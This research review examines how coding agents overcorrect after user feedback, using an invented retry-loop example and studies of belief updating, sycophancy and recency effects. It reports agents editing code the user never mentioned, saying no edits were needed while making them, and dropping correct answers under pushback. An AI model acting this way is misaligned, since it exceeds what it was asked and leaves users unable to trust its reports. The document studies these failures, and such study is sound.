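# Overcorrection after feedback in coding agents, and what it shows about learning in context

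## What overcorrection looks like in a coding session

Overcorrection means responding to a correction by changing more than it gives reason to change. In a coding agent, those changes are edits to software. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read, edit and run code over many steps. A developer types a request in ordinary words, and the agent searches the project, changes files, runs the tests and reports what it did. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the most widely used. Developers often correct these agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that users pushed back against the agent's output in 41% of turns in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real coding sessions.

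The harness is the program around the model. The model only produces text, and the harness treats some of that text as commands. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the harness sends a request, the model answers with text or tool calls, and the harness runs the tools, appends their output to the conversation and sends the next request. The model's context is all the text it reads before it produces its next output, including a description of every tool and the system prompt, which holds standing instructions from the maker of the product.

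The user's text is a small part of what a coding agent sends to the model. Paixão and colleagues intercepted the first request from 1,886 releases of five coding agents. In the Claude Code request they print, the user's sentence makes up 0.03% of the total. Their test sentence was only five words long, so a real instruction would make up a larger but still small share.

A correction reaches the model as one more message in the context. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns input into output. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents at Meta, describes the agent's next message and action as a draw from a distribution, slightly simplified here as f(· | T, u, m), where T is the record of the session so far, u is the newest user message, and m covers the system prompt and the tool descriptions. A correction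 changes u and then becomes part of T, but it does not change f. The record then contains the code the user disliked, the objection to it and the agent's earlier replies, and the model works out again at every step what they imply. The effect is gone when the session ends, unless somebody saves the correction as text and supplies it again later. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, built a tool that does this by storing corrections as rules and bringing them into later tasks, without changing the model.

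Agents also write the commits and pull requests that record the code's history. A commit is a saved set of changes with a short message attached. A pull request is a proposal to merge commits into a project's shared code, with a description for reviewers. Willison's (2026) guide to working with agents includes prompts as short as "Combine last three commits with a better commit message". Code, comments, commit messages and pull request descriptions are artifacts, text that outlives the conversation. Gerrit, a code review tool, has commit message standards meant to give future developers "clear, long-term context". A developer who reads a commit two years later can see the message and the code but usually not the chat.

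### The load_prices() example

An invented case makes the behaviour concrete. A user asks an agent for a function that fetches prices from a server, and the agent writes this:

```python
def load_prices(url):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return fetch(url)
        except NetworkError:
            if attempt == 2:
                raise
            time.sleep(1)
```

If the network fails, the function waits a second and tries again, and it reports the error only after the third failure. The user reads it and writes: "Don't retry here, let the error through." A proportionate response removes the loop:

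```python
def load_prices(url):
    return fetch(url)
```

An overcorrecting agent does this, then also removes the retry loops from three other functions in the project, load_rates(), load_holidays() and send_report(), which the user hadn't mentioned. It adds the comment "No retries, errors are passed through as requested" above the remaining line of load_prices() and commits everything with the message "Remove retry logic per feedback". The tests may well still pass, and nobody notices the missing loop in send_report() until the network drops in the middle of a report.

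A proportionate response makes the change the correction calls for everywhere it applies, and changes nothing else. If load_prices() had contained a second retry loop further down, leaving it in place would have been as much a failure as making unwarranted changes.

### Four ways to go too far

The three stripped functions are an example of too wide a scope, where the agent makes the right kind of change in too many places. In overcorrection this excess is a response to a correction, but developers also see similar excess before they have corrected anything. In *The agent over-applies everything*, Zharkov writes that an agent asked for a loading state also added an error state, a retry mechanism and a skeleton screen. Zharkov went through 767 sessions from moving a mobile app to the web and counted 1,703 uses of "don't" or "should not" in messages on the web side alone.

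An agent can swing to the opposite extreme within a single line, because the swing is a matter of how far the agent goes, wherever the change is. A user calls a comment too long, and the agent deletes it. In load_prices(), the user objected to one way of handling errors, but the agent might stop handling them altogether. If the loop also set a ten-second time limit on each request, which has nothing to do with retrying, the agent might remove that too. Or the next function it writes, which reads an optional settings file, might crash whenever the file is missing.

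The user's correction may also be mistaken. Suppose the user says "Don't retry here," but the price server always refuses the first connection after an idle night, and a note in the project explains this. The correction expresses a preference, which the user is entitled to, but it also rests on a false assumption about the server, so it justifies less than it asks for. A proportionate agent would point to the note and let the user decide, whereas an agent that yields would delete the retry loop without mentioning the note. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) gives some reason to expect agents to yield, because in its question-answering experiments the model revised its confidence after contrary advice more than the evidence justified.

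*SWE-Touch* (2026) tests a related situation in code, where the user edits the files and some of those edits conflict with the task. The conflicting edits overturned 15.9% of the cases that agents had mostly solved without them. In 63.3% of the failures examined, the run ended with the user's conflicting behaviour still active. Some models were probably deferring to the user, but an agent that never inspected the edited lines would produce the same result. Editing a file also differs from giving the agent written criticism.

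The comment and the commit message in the example are leakage, which is conversation content left in an artifact whose later readers do not need it. Someone new to load_prices() would read a comment about retries that are not there, requested by a person it does not identify. The commit message "Let load_prices() raise network errors" would have described the same change without referring to the conversation. Leakage can occur in an otherwise perfect edit, so checking only the code's behaviour would miss it. Some information from a conversation does belong in the file. If the user had explained that the calling program does its own retrying, a comment saying so would help the next developer.

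### Ignoring and forgetting are different failures

Agents often ignore a correction, leaving the loop in or replacing it with a cleverer loop. They also often forget a correction, removing the loop and then writing another in the same function an hour later. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), models received targeted feedback from another model that had near-complete access to the correct answers, and they still levelled off below the accuracy that such help should have allowed. Zhou and colleagues drew 29 checks from real corrections to coding agents and tested six models on later tasks. With an off-the-shelf memory system that retrieved past corrections, the agents still violated 57.5% of the checks. With all the rules in the context, they violated 45%.

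Overcorrection is partly, but not entirely, the opposite extreme from ignoring feedback, so tuning an agent to a point between the two may not be enough. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) gave a small language model 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in certain situations, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." With the methods available at the time, the better the model followed a piece of feedback where it applied, the more its behaviour also changed where it did not. The model is old and the tasks were mostly ordinary chat, but the trade-off explains why making an agent follow feedback more strongly is a risky remedy.

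A single reply can also undercorrect and overcorrect at once, by keeping the error that was criticised and changing something that wasn't. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models revise their work after each failed attempt. In one task, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs and was instructed to decline off-topic questions, but it answered one about whether AI makes painting irrelevant. The feedback pointed out that it should have declined. The model still answered the question in all five attempts, but changed the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions.

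### Why proportion is hard to judge

Much of the difficulty in the example comes from the word "here". It may mean this function, this file, or this kind of call, which would include every function that makes network calls. Stephan and colleagues distinguish in-scope prompts, where a piece of feedback applies, from out-of-scope prompts, which are unrelated to it, and near-scope prompts, which resemble in-scope ones but should still leave behaviour unchanged. If the feedback is to answer specific Python coding questions with code only, a request for a queue class in Python is in scope, while a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing is near-scope. After "Don't retry here", the loop in load_rates() is near-scope on the narrow reading and in scope on the wide one, and the instruction alone doesn't establish which reading is correct.

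Human code reviewers avoid some of this by attaching each comment to a line. Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, measured how much this helps. Seven models received the same requested changes to R scripts, either as a plain list or as comments that quoted the relevant line. With the comments, four of the five smaller models, which ran on a local machine, produced correct scripts 24% to 46% more often, and a follow-up experiment traced the gain mainly to the quoted code. Lamberti then kept the comments' wording but moved their pointers to wrong lines, in one version usually in a neighbouring function. The models followed the pointers, and correctness fell sharply. These models therefore depend heavily on being told where a comment belongs, and a user who types "here" into a chat window often gives them little information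 about the location.

In a correction such as "Don't retry here", the word "here" limits the instruction to a particular time as well as a particular place in the code. Zhou and colleagues note that some corrections state general expectations while others apply only to one project or situation. Their tool discards instructions that concern only the current task, and it does not activate a rule whose scope it cannot determine. An ordinary session has no such filter, so the correction stays in the context while the agent writes the next ten functions.

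Complaints also differ in how much change they warrant. *SWE-chat* distinguishes corrections, where the user keeps the goal but redirects the approach, from rejections, where the user throws the work out and wants a different approach, and from reports that something is still broken. A sweeping rewrite is proportionate after a rejection. An agent can also mistake a question for a complaint. Tang and colleagues describe a developer who asked "why is slide 2 showing landscape". The agent took this as an objection and forced the document to the squarer 4:3 format. In the next message, the developer asked for the whole presentation in 16:9 landscape.

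That developer wanted the wide change, but in the other direction. The user in the load_prices() example may want a wide change too. If they think retries hide outages, an agent that changed only load_prices() would have done too little, and they would be annoyed to have to repeat the remark for each of the other three functions. When the feedback is ambiguous, the agent can remove the one loop and mention the other three in its reply, which gives the user one more line to read. It can also ask first, but users tire of being asked. Tang and colleagues found developers who had told their agents to stop asking for confirmation and got asked anyway.

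### How close existing studies come

No published study appears to measure the whole behaviour, so the following sections assemble evidence on its parts. Field studies tend to record it under other categories. Tang and colleagues found 16,118 breakdowns in 20,574 real sessions, identifying each by the developer's objection. In 38% the agent violated an explicit constraint, in 27% it misread what the developer wanted, and in 10% it went beyond the stated scope (a breakdown could fall into several categories). These categories don't distinguish overreach after a first request from overreach after a correction. At Meta, Nanda and colleagues found unrequested changes in 6.6% of roughly 43,000 agent runs and failures to follow instructions in 16%. They counted both ignored feedback and excessive editing as failures to follow instructions, so the 16% figure combines opposite errors.

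To study how models respond to feedback, Yen and colleagues had a model label 842 revisions from four benchmarks, two of them coding benchmarks. Of these revisions, 22% addressed none of the feedback, 34% addressed some of it, and 44% addressed all of it. Many of those that addressed all of it still failed because they broke a requirement the previous attempt had met. This was much less of a problem in the coding tasks, which asked for short, self-contained functions and so left little else to break.

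*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest controlled test of coding agents. It used 60 Java programs that left little to improve. A simulated novice asked Codex or Claude Code ten times in a row to refactor each program, that is, to tidy the code without changing what it does. The novice never named a file, a target or a reason. Across five models and 3,000 turns, the agents left the code untouched only 454 times. The first pass improved the programs by standard quality measures, but later passes hardly did. On the short programs, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped earliest, after about three turns on average, but it started again as the requests continued and changed lines amounting to 6.7 times the original code. On the longer programs, it made edits in 71.7% of the turns in which it declared that none were needed. A keyword search identified those declarations,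 so this figure may include turns that were flagged by mistake.

The novice in this test never corrects anything, and "refactor further" is a request for change, so part of the editing is just the agents doing what they were asked. Jiang and colleagues also tried a simulated expert who gave concrete directions. With the expert, the agents changed more code before they first stopped. This result is hard to interpret because concrete directions also warrant more edits.

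## How strongly models react when they are contradicted

Judging that a reaction is too strong requires a standard for how strong it should have been. For changes of belief, the standard from probability theory is the Bayesian observer, an ideal reasoner who revises probabilities exactly as far as the evidence warrants. Suppose a model must choose between answers A and B and is 80% sure of B. Then a source that is right 70% of the time says A. The probability that B is correct and the source is wrong is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the probability that A is correct and the source is right is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. These are the only two cases in which the source says A, so by Bayes' rule the model's confidence in B should fall to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%.

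The Bayesian observer has lost 17 points of confidence and still answers B. It would switch only if the source's reliability exceeded its own starting confidence of 80%. If the source had said B, the observer's confidence would have risen by 10 points, to 90%. Disagreement moves a confident Bayesian observer further than agreement does, so a larger reaction to disagreement isn't in itself a sign of bias. A fair test should compare each change in confidence with the change the evidence warranted.

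### Too much weight on the objection

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, ran such a test in two turns. In the first, a model chose between two latitudes for a city, for example 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. In the second, the prompt gave another language model's answer and stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%, and told the first model that it could change its answer. The adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could choose whether its advice agreed, disagreed or was blank. They also either left the model's first answer visible or replaced it with "xx".

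The researchers tested Google's Gemma 3 12B most thoroughly, on 2,000 questions in 36 versions each. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to each answer letter, rescaled to match how often the model was right. When the model couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule warranted, while agreeing advice moved it 1.1 times as far. When the model could see its first answer, the figure for opposing advice was 2.0, after the researchers subtracted the boost in confidence from seeing the answer.

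In the example above, a drop 2.58 times as large would be 43 points, which would leave B at 37% and make the model switch to A. This is only an illustration, because 2.58 summarises many levels of confidence and accuracy and need not hold in any one case. Such ratios also become very large when the warranted change is close to zero.

The model's choices also show that it gives opposing advice too much weight. A Bayesian observer would ignore advice from a source with 50% accuracy, because it is no better than a coin toss. Given such advice, and with its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B gave up that answer more than half the time unless its confidence had been above 77%. When the stated accuracy was 70%, the threshold rose to 96%, whereas a Bayesian observer would have kept any answer it was more than 70% sure of.

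### The opposite pull of a visible answer

Seeing its own earlier answer made Gemma 3 12B less likely to change it. Across all kinds of advice, the model changed 13.1% of its answers when they were visible and 32.5% when they were hidden. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias. The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model. In a separate test with easy questions about even numbers, the researchers replaced the model's answer with a wrong one. The model changed it 74.5% of the time, so simple copying doesn't explain the bias.

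A coding agent usually has its earlier code in the context, recorded as its own output, so the visible condition resembles a coding session more closely. The headline ratios are a poor guide to that condition, because they leave out the boost from the visible answer. A better guide is how far final confidence in the first answer ended above or below the Bayesian value once both biases had acted:

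| Model, after opposing advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 30 points too low | 9 points too high |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34 points too low | 1 point too high |
| GPT-4o | 31 points too low | 25 points too low |

In the two Gemma models, the pull of the earlier answer offset the overreaction or slightly outweighed it. In GPT-4o it barely helped, and that model switched in 84% of the cases where it could see its own answer and the advice opposed it. OpenAI's o1-preview did not expose its probabilities, so the same analysis was not possible, and a small DeepSeek model failed to follow the advice at all. All three models in the table put too much weight on the objection, but only GPT-4o clearly overreacted on balance in the condition that matters most for coding.

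### Evidence from newer models

These models are old by now, and no one seems to have published the same test on current ones. In the nearest equivalent, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.4, chose batches of chemical and biological experiments, looked at the results and chose again. Nobody could say exactly how far each result should have moved the models' beliefs, so the researchers relied on the fact that a Bayesian observer does not expect its next revision to raise or lower its confidence on average. In the A and B example, the source has a 62% chance of agreeing, which would raise confidence to 90%, and a 38% chance of disagreeing, which would lower it to 63%. Weighted by those chances, the two outcomes average 80%, which is where the observer started. If a model's strong beliefs regularly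 weaken when results come in, and its weak ones strengthen, the model is overreacting to the results.

All five models showed this pattern. It was strongest after the first batch of results, and later revisions were closer to the right size. Another language model estimated the beliefs from the written reasoning, so the estimates are noisy, and noise can look like overreaction. An estimate that is too high by chance will tend to be lower the next time, even if the belief hasn't changed. Akke and colleagues allowed for this, which earlier tests had not done, and still found overreaction. However, their models were responding to data, not to someone telling them they were wrong.

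Recent models can do the arithmetic of updating probabilities when a prompt supplies the numbers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented protein classes and experiments, gave models all the relevant probabilities and asked for updated ones after each result. The models' answers were far from the correct values with reasoning switched off, but recent open models such as Gemma 4 31B came very close with it switched on, and their few errors were slips in calculation. Overreaction in such models is therefore unlikely to come from an inability to apply Bayes' rule. But when a user objects to a piece of code, the agent isn't told how often the user is right or asked to calculate a probability.

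Other studies had a simulated user object and counted the answers that changed. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the two models abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers for wrong ones, but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) has a formula for the net effect. If a is the share of answers that were right at first, c the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k the share of right answers it gives up, then

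change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak.

Objecting raises accuracy only if the initial accuracy, a, is below c/(c + k). This break-even point is roughly 23% and 25% for the two small models just mentioned, so a user who objected to every answer would lower accuracy unless the models were wrong at least about three-quarters of the time. In *Room to Reconsider*, Qwen3-4B could write a full reply before settling on an answer. Its break-even point was 93.2% and its initial accuracy was 85.9%, so objections helped on balance. It still abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

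An objection that follows every answer, right or wrong, is no evidence of an error. But the model has no way to detect this, and real users presumably object more often when something is wrong, so some of the yielding in these tests may be reasonable. The latitude experiment avoids this problem by stating accuracies, which makes it better evidence of overreaction than most studies of pushback, despite its age.

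Results for larger models are mixed. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) gave GPT-5 a score of 0.10 or less for sycophancy, meaning undue deference to the user, in both of its scenarios. At the lowest reasoning effort in one of them, however, GPT-5 scored 0.76 for stubbornness. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), the models had complete evidence for the right answer, but when a user insisted on a wrong one, accuracy still fell by 32.9 points for Nvidia's Nemotron and by 12.6 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Of the 67 right answers that gpt-oss lost, only 19 changed to the user's answer, while 34 became abstentions. A model can therefore drop a sound position under pressure without adopting the critic's, which bears on the swings to the opposite extreme that coding agents sometimes make.

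*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested the most recent models in this group of studies, including gpt-6.1-sol and claude-sonnet-5.5, on single sentences that made a statement more or less likely. In 13 of 15 set-ups, the models changed their judgements less when the prompt introduced the sentence with "Someone said that" than when it presented the sentence as something they had learned. The difference ranged from 2 to 9 percentage points. So these models discount hearsay, but the data specify only the correct direction of each change and can't show whether the discount was large enough.

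When an agent is contradicted, its own account of its reaction is unreliable evidence of how strongly it reacted. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), models that read both images and text often changed their answers after a user repeated an assertion, yet their average reported confidence never moved by more than 8 points. A model can also admit an error without changing its answer. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes a model that correctly dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1989. When a user doubted this, the model agreed that it had been wrong, apologised and gave 1989 again.

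### When models change too little

In other experiments, models reacted too weakly, so it is not true in general that language models overreact to what they read. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven open models the results of 100 flips of a coin that could be biased, one at a time, and asked them to predict the next. A Bayesian observer with no initial opinion about the bias puts the chance of heads at (1 + h)/(2 + t) after h heads in t flips, which is 30% after two heads in eight. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

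The coin test may exaggerate the second error. The prompt asked for a prediction, and the best prediction for a coin that lands heads three times in four is always heads. A model that puts nearly all its probability on "heads" could therefore still have a sensible estimate of the bias. But Samanta and colleagues found a similar pattern when models judged how urgently patients needed care. Each model classified between 54% and 95% of the urgent cases as emergencies. Both tests also used old models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

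Models can react less strongly to new evidence as an interaction gets longer. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss play repeated games against opponents whose type the models had to work out from their moves. If one type of opponent plays a move 80% of the time and another plays it 40% of the time, seeing that move should double the odds in favour of the first type. The researchers estimated the models' beliefs from their internal activity and compared the changes in those beliefs with the changes the evidence warranted. In Llama 3.1 70B, the changes were about the right size in the early rounds and too small later on. The other models and games showed a similar decline. The correlation between the actual and warranted changes also weakened, falling by more than half by the tenth round of the simplest games.

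These findings are compatible with the latitude results. In the games, the model received evidence through a long series of similar moves, each carrying little information, while in the latitude test a single message openly contradicted it. A correction in a coding session combines features of both, because it is an explicit objection that may arrive after hours of work. None of these experiments tested that combination, and the objection's position in the context may also matter.

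Agents can also fail to react to errors their own tools report. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models became more likely to write a tool call once the context contained that call and its error. They wrote that exact call in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failed attempt. This happened mostly because the call was in the context, and the error message made little difference. Yen and colleagues found that on coding tasks, some models, particularly DeepSeek and Qwen models, resubmitted the same failed code after feedback.

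### A correction is also an instruction

All these experiments treat a contradiction as evidence about what is true. A user's correction is also an instruction from someone entitled to give it, and Bayes' rule doesn't account for that authority. In the load_prices() example, the user wrote "Don't retry here, let the error through." Suppose the agent is 95% sure that retrying is the better design, and that this user is right about such questions 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the agent should still be 89% sure after the correction. It should remove the retry loop anyway, because the user decides how the program handles errors. The agent can state its objection, but obeying while disagreeing is not an overreaction.

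The correction is binding only for the code it covers. For load_rates(), which the user didn't mention, it is evidence of what they might want, and that evidence can be weak. Suppose the agent at first considers two readings equally likely: the user dislikes this one loop, or dislikes retry loops throughout the project. Someone with the narrow objection might include the word "here" 90% of the time, and someone with the wide one 30% of the time. After reading "here", the agent should put the narrow reading at 75%. These numbers are invented, but in this example a 25% chance remains that the user wants the other loops gone, so the agent should mention them and ask before deleting them.

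The latitude experiment tested only the evidential part, because its advice came from a supposed fellow model and the prompt left the choice open. Models might react more strongly to an objection from the user, but measuring the difference would require giving them the same objection, with the same stated reliability, from a source with authority and from one without. Tests that do involve users mostly concern facts. *BASIL* (2025), which uses Bayes' rule to identify sycophancy, would count a jump in confidence from 70% to 95% as sycophantic if the user had offered an opinion and no evidence. That may be too strict for a software project, where the user often knows things that the files do not contain, such as what the calling program expects. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes abandoning a right answer after pushback that offers no evidence from correcting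 a wrong one after real evidence. That distinction works for the date of a historical event, but there may be no right answer to whether load_prices() should retry until the user has chosen.

Models also don't always act on their beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that their models would have earned more in about 95% of the simple repeated games if they had acted on the beliefs found in their internal activity. An agent could therefore overestimate how much a user dislikes retries and still change only load_prices(), or it could judge the remark correctly and still remove the retry loops from all four functions.

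## Why the latest message counts most, and how its influence fades

If a user writes "use tabs" and later "use spaces", the agent should use spaces, because the later instruction replaces the earlier one. In a recency effect, by contrast, the same content has more influence because it comes later in the context, even when the order carries no information. Suppose a user asks the agent to remove the retries from load_prices() and to keep them in load_rates(). These requests don't conflict, so the agent should produce the same code whichever comes first. The agent shows a recency effect if it removes the retries from load_rates() only when the removal request comes last.

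The Bayesian observer is the standard for weighing evidence. It multiplies the odds of a claim by one factor for each independent piece of evidence, so the order of the pieces doesn't affect the result. If one piece triples the odds and another halves them, the odds end up 1.5 times as high whichever comes first.

A correction always comes after the thing it corrects, so it is hard to tell whether an agent gives it priority because it is a correction or because it is recent. Suppose the session with load_prices() had opened with "This server is unreliable, so handle network failures." The later "Don't retry here" rightly overrides that instruction for load_prices(), but not for send_report(). If the agent stops following the opening instruction in send_report() only because it is forty messages old, that is an effect of recency.

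### How position enters the calculation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes a query, which is a list of numbers, for the token it is working on, and a key for each token it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the higher that token's score, s. The head then turns the scores into weights:

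weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

It adds up the information from all the tokens in proportion to these weights. The weights sum to one, so giving one token more weight leaves less for the others.

The scores also reflect position. Some models add a position code to each token's numbers at the start, and others rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Take two messages that match the query equally well. With equal scores, each gets half the weight. If position adds 1 to the score of the later message, the split becomes 73% to 27%. (These numbers are invented, and a real model has hundreds of heads that differ in how they treat position.)

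In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a few film reviews labelled positive or negative and had it label another. Changing only the order of four examples could raise the accuracy of a small version of the model from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. After three positive examples and a final negative one, the model answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time, although half the test reviews were positive.

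That gap is between a very good order and a very bad one, and the average effect of position can be much smaller. In *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, Nguyen and Wong (2023) measured an example's influence as the average accuracy of prompts with it minus that of prompts without it. When they tried all 24 orders of four examples on an open model, OPT-6.7B, influence rose by about 2 percentage points from the first position to the last. The estimates also varied more at later positions, so an example placed late could do more good or more harm than the same example placed early.

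In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) traced part of the effect to attention scores. In two open models they found 12 attention heads, about 1% of the total, that carried much of the label information from the examples to the answer. Disabling heads in this group cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. Position raised the scores of later examples in these heads, and when the researchers removed its contribution there, accuracy varied 17% less between orderings of the examples. Yu and Ananiadou attribute the remaining variation to earlier layers, where position also affects how much information the model gathers from each example.

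Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured the bias layer by layer in four older models, the largest of them Llama 3 8B. They slid a ten-word window along a text so that every word took every position in turn, and estimated how much each position contributed to predicting the next word. Without any bias, the last two positions would carry 20% of the importance. They carried 30% to 40% in the early layers, and their share grew with depth until the final word carried nearly all the importance. The extra weight on the opening words was small and shrank in later layers. Scrambling the words hardly changed these patterns, so they come from the model rather than the text.

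Part of this follows from how such models work. A model makes its prediction from the final position, so attention heads must have moved any information it uses from earlier words to that position by the last layer. Growing concentration at the end therefore doesn't mean the model ignored the beginning. Rahimi and colleagues also deliberately excluded code, and a ten-word window is much shorter than a coding session.

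### Order effects that are not recency

The order of information affects newer models too, though the latest item doesn't always have the most influence. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, act as the court in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The models read the evidence in three rounds and decided after each whether to convict. The evidence most favourable to conviction came first in one version and last in the other. The models convicted more often when it came first, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. Cheng and colleagues call this a primacy bias, the opposite of a recency effect.

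Verdicts should differ in the early rounds, though, because the model has read different evidence in the two versions. After the first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87.0% of the trials with the strong evidence first and in 21.9% with it last. Only the final round compares verdicts on the same evidence. Cheng and colleagues also found that convictions fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong, which looks more like a reaction to the latest item than like primacy. Some of that fall was warranted if the late items favoured the defendant.

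Earlier verdicts can also influence later ones, which *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) calls the accumulated message effect. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 other items with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts. The history changed a model's usual verdict in 15.3% of all cases and about 29% of code review cases. The effect was roughly twice as large on items where the model's verdict had varied in fresh conversations, and five earlier turns had as much effect as fifty.

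The direction of the shift is less clear than its size. Temkit describes a drift towards "no", but by the paper's formula the negative scores mean fewer "no" answers after a mostly negative or mixed history. In a separate check on two small models, the probability of "yes" rose after every kind of history.

Temkit concludes that position is irrelevant, because five one-sided turns had the same effect whether they came at the start of a fifty-turn conversation, came at the end, or were spread through it. The test was weak because it used only two small models and the other 45 turns were an even mix of verdicts. Fifty evenly mixed turns shifted those models about as much, so the five one-sided turns may have added nothing in any position. The experiment also had no user who objected to anything, so it is only a rough guide to how models respond to corrections.

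In *Lost-in-the-Later*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) report the result that is hardest to reconcile with recency. They gave six models up to 50 short sentences from a Wikipedia article, asked for an account of the topic, and checked which sentences the answers drew on. All the models used the first quarter of the sentences most and the last quarter least, and the gap widened as the context grew. Shuffling the sentences changed the pattern by only about 5%, so the tendency of Wikipedia articles to put important facts first doesn't explain it.

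The difference in tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. GPT-3 had to output a single label, so a small advantage for the last example could decide the answer. An account of a topic can include many facts, and a model that works through them in order and stops when the answer seems long enough will leave out the last ones, even if it attends well to late text. Tao and colleagues' sentences were also background material, whereas a correction is itself the request, and chat models are trained to answer the newest user message.

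Length matters too. When Rahimi and colleagues widened their window to fifty words, the middle lost more influence, but influence still peaked at the end. In a longer context, a late passage can therefore be too far from the start to benefit from primacy and too far from the end to benefit from recency. None of these studies varied task and length together, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, the latest message should have an advantage when an agent decides whether a function keeps its retry loop, because that decision resembles choosing a label. Summarising a long session is more like Tao and colleagues' task, so the agent might leave out a late correction.

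Tao and colleagues also mixed true and false sentences in the context. Most of the models drew more on the context when the true sentences came first. The researchers compare true sentences that came second to late corrections, but nothing in the context identified them as corrections, so the models had no instruction to give them priority.

The public evidence about coding agents themselves is a remark by a developer. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) mentions that earlier Claude models were sometimes more likely to follow instructions at the end of the context than at the start. Partly for this reason, Claude Code used to give some tool instructions in both the system prompt and the tool descriptions. Anthropic has since removed the repeats, and it cut the system prompt by more than 80% for models such as Claude Opus 5 without a measurable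 loss on its coding evaluations. This suggests that the effect is weaker in newer models, but the article doesn't measure it in either generation.

### What happens after a user changes their mind

In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) looked at what happens inside models when a new instruction replaces an old one. They used eight open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, and dialogues in which a user searches for things like restaurants and hotels. A user might ask for Italian food and switch to Chinese a few turns later. The model then has to write a database query with the current value.

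To check what the models retained after the change, the researchers first trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to choose between the old value and the new one, so guessing would be right half the time. Where the user had mentioned the old value, the classifiers identified it 87% to 90% of the time, and they did slightly better where the user had mentioned the new one. This was expected, because models of this type can't revise what they computed for earlier tokens. Just before the query, where the model has to act, the classifiers identified the current value only 48% to 58% of the time, which is close to chance. The information must have been available in some other form, since the larger models usually chose correctly in a controlled version of the task.

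Dokme and Heck tested whether the old mention still affected the outcome by masking it, which stopped the rest of the model from attending to those words. In each of their 214 pairs of dialogues, the same value appeared in the same place, and only a closing remark determined whether it still applied. Masking lowered the support for that value by an average of 14.7 units when it still applied and 6.3 units when the user had replaced it. Each unit changes the odds between the two values by a factor of about 2.7. Recency can't explain the difference, because the masked words were in the same position in both versions. The later instruction rightly took priority, but the replaced value kept part of its influence.

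The next experiment followed this influence over time. Let z be the logarithm of the odds of the old value against the new one. Dokme and Heck masked each original mention separately and calculated

C_new = z(new mention masked) − z

C_old = z − z(old mention masked)

D = C_new − C_old

A positive D means that the model's preference depends more on the new mention than on the old one. These are the values for four of the eight models:

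| Model | At the change | 1 turn later | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | 19.21 | 3.14 | 1.68 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| Llama 70B | 9.28 | 1.41 | 0.36 | −0.12 | −0.55 |
| Llama 8B | 8.58 | −0.23 | −0.85 | −1.13 | −1.72 |
| OLMo 7B | 8.42 | −1.68 | −2.02 | −2.86 | −2.99 |

In all eight models, the new mention had a large advantage at the change but had lost most of it one turn later. After four turns, four models showed no clear difference, and the other four depended more on the old mention. The old mention was still influential at that point, with a C_old between 4.7 and 11.6 units.

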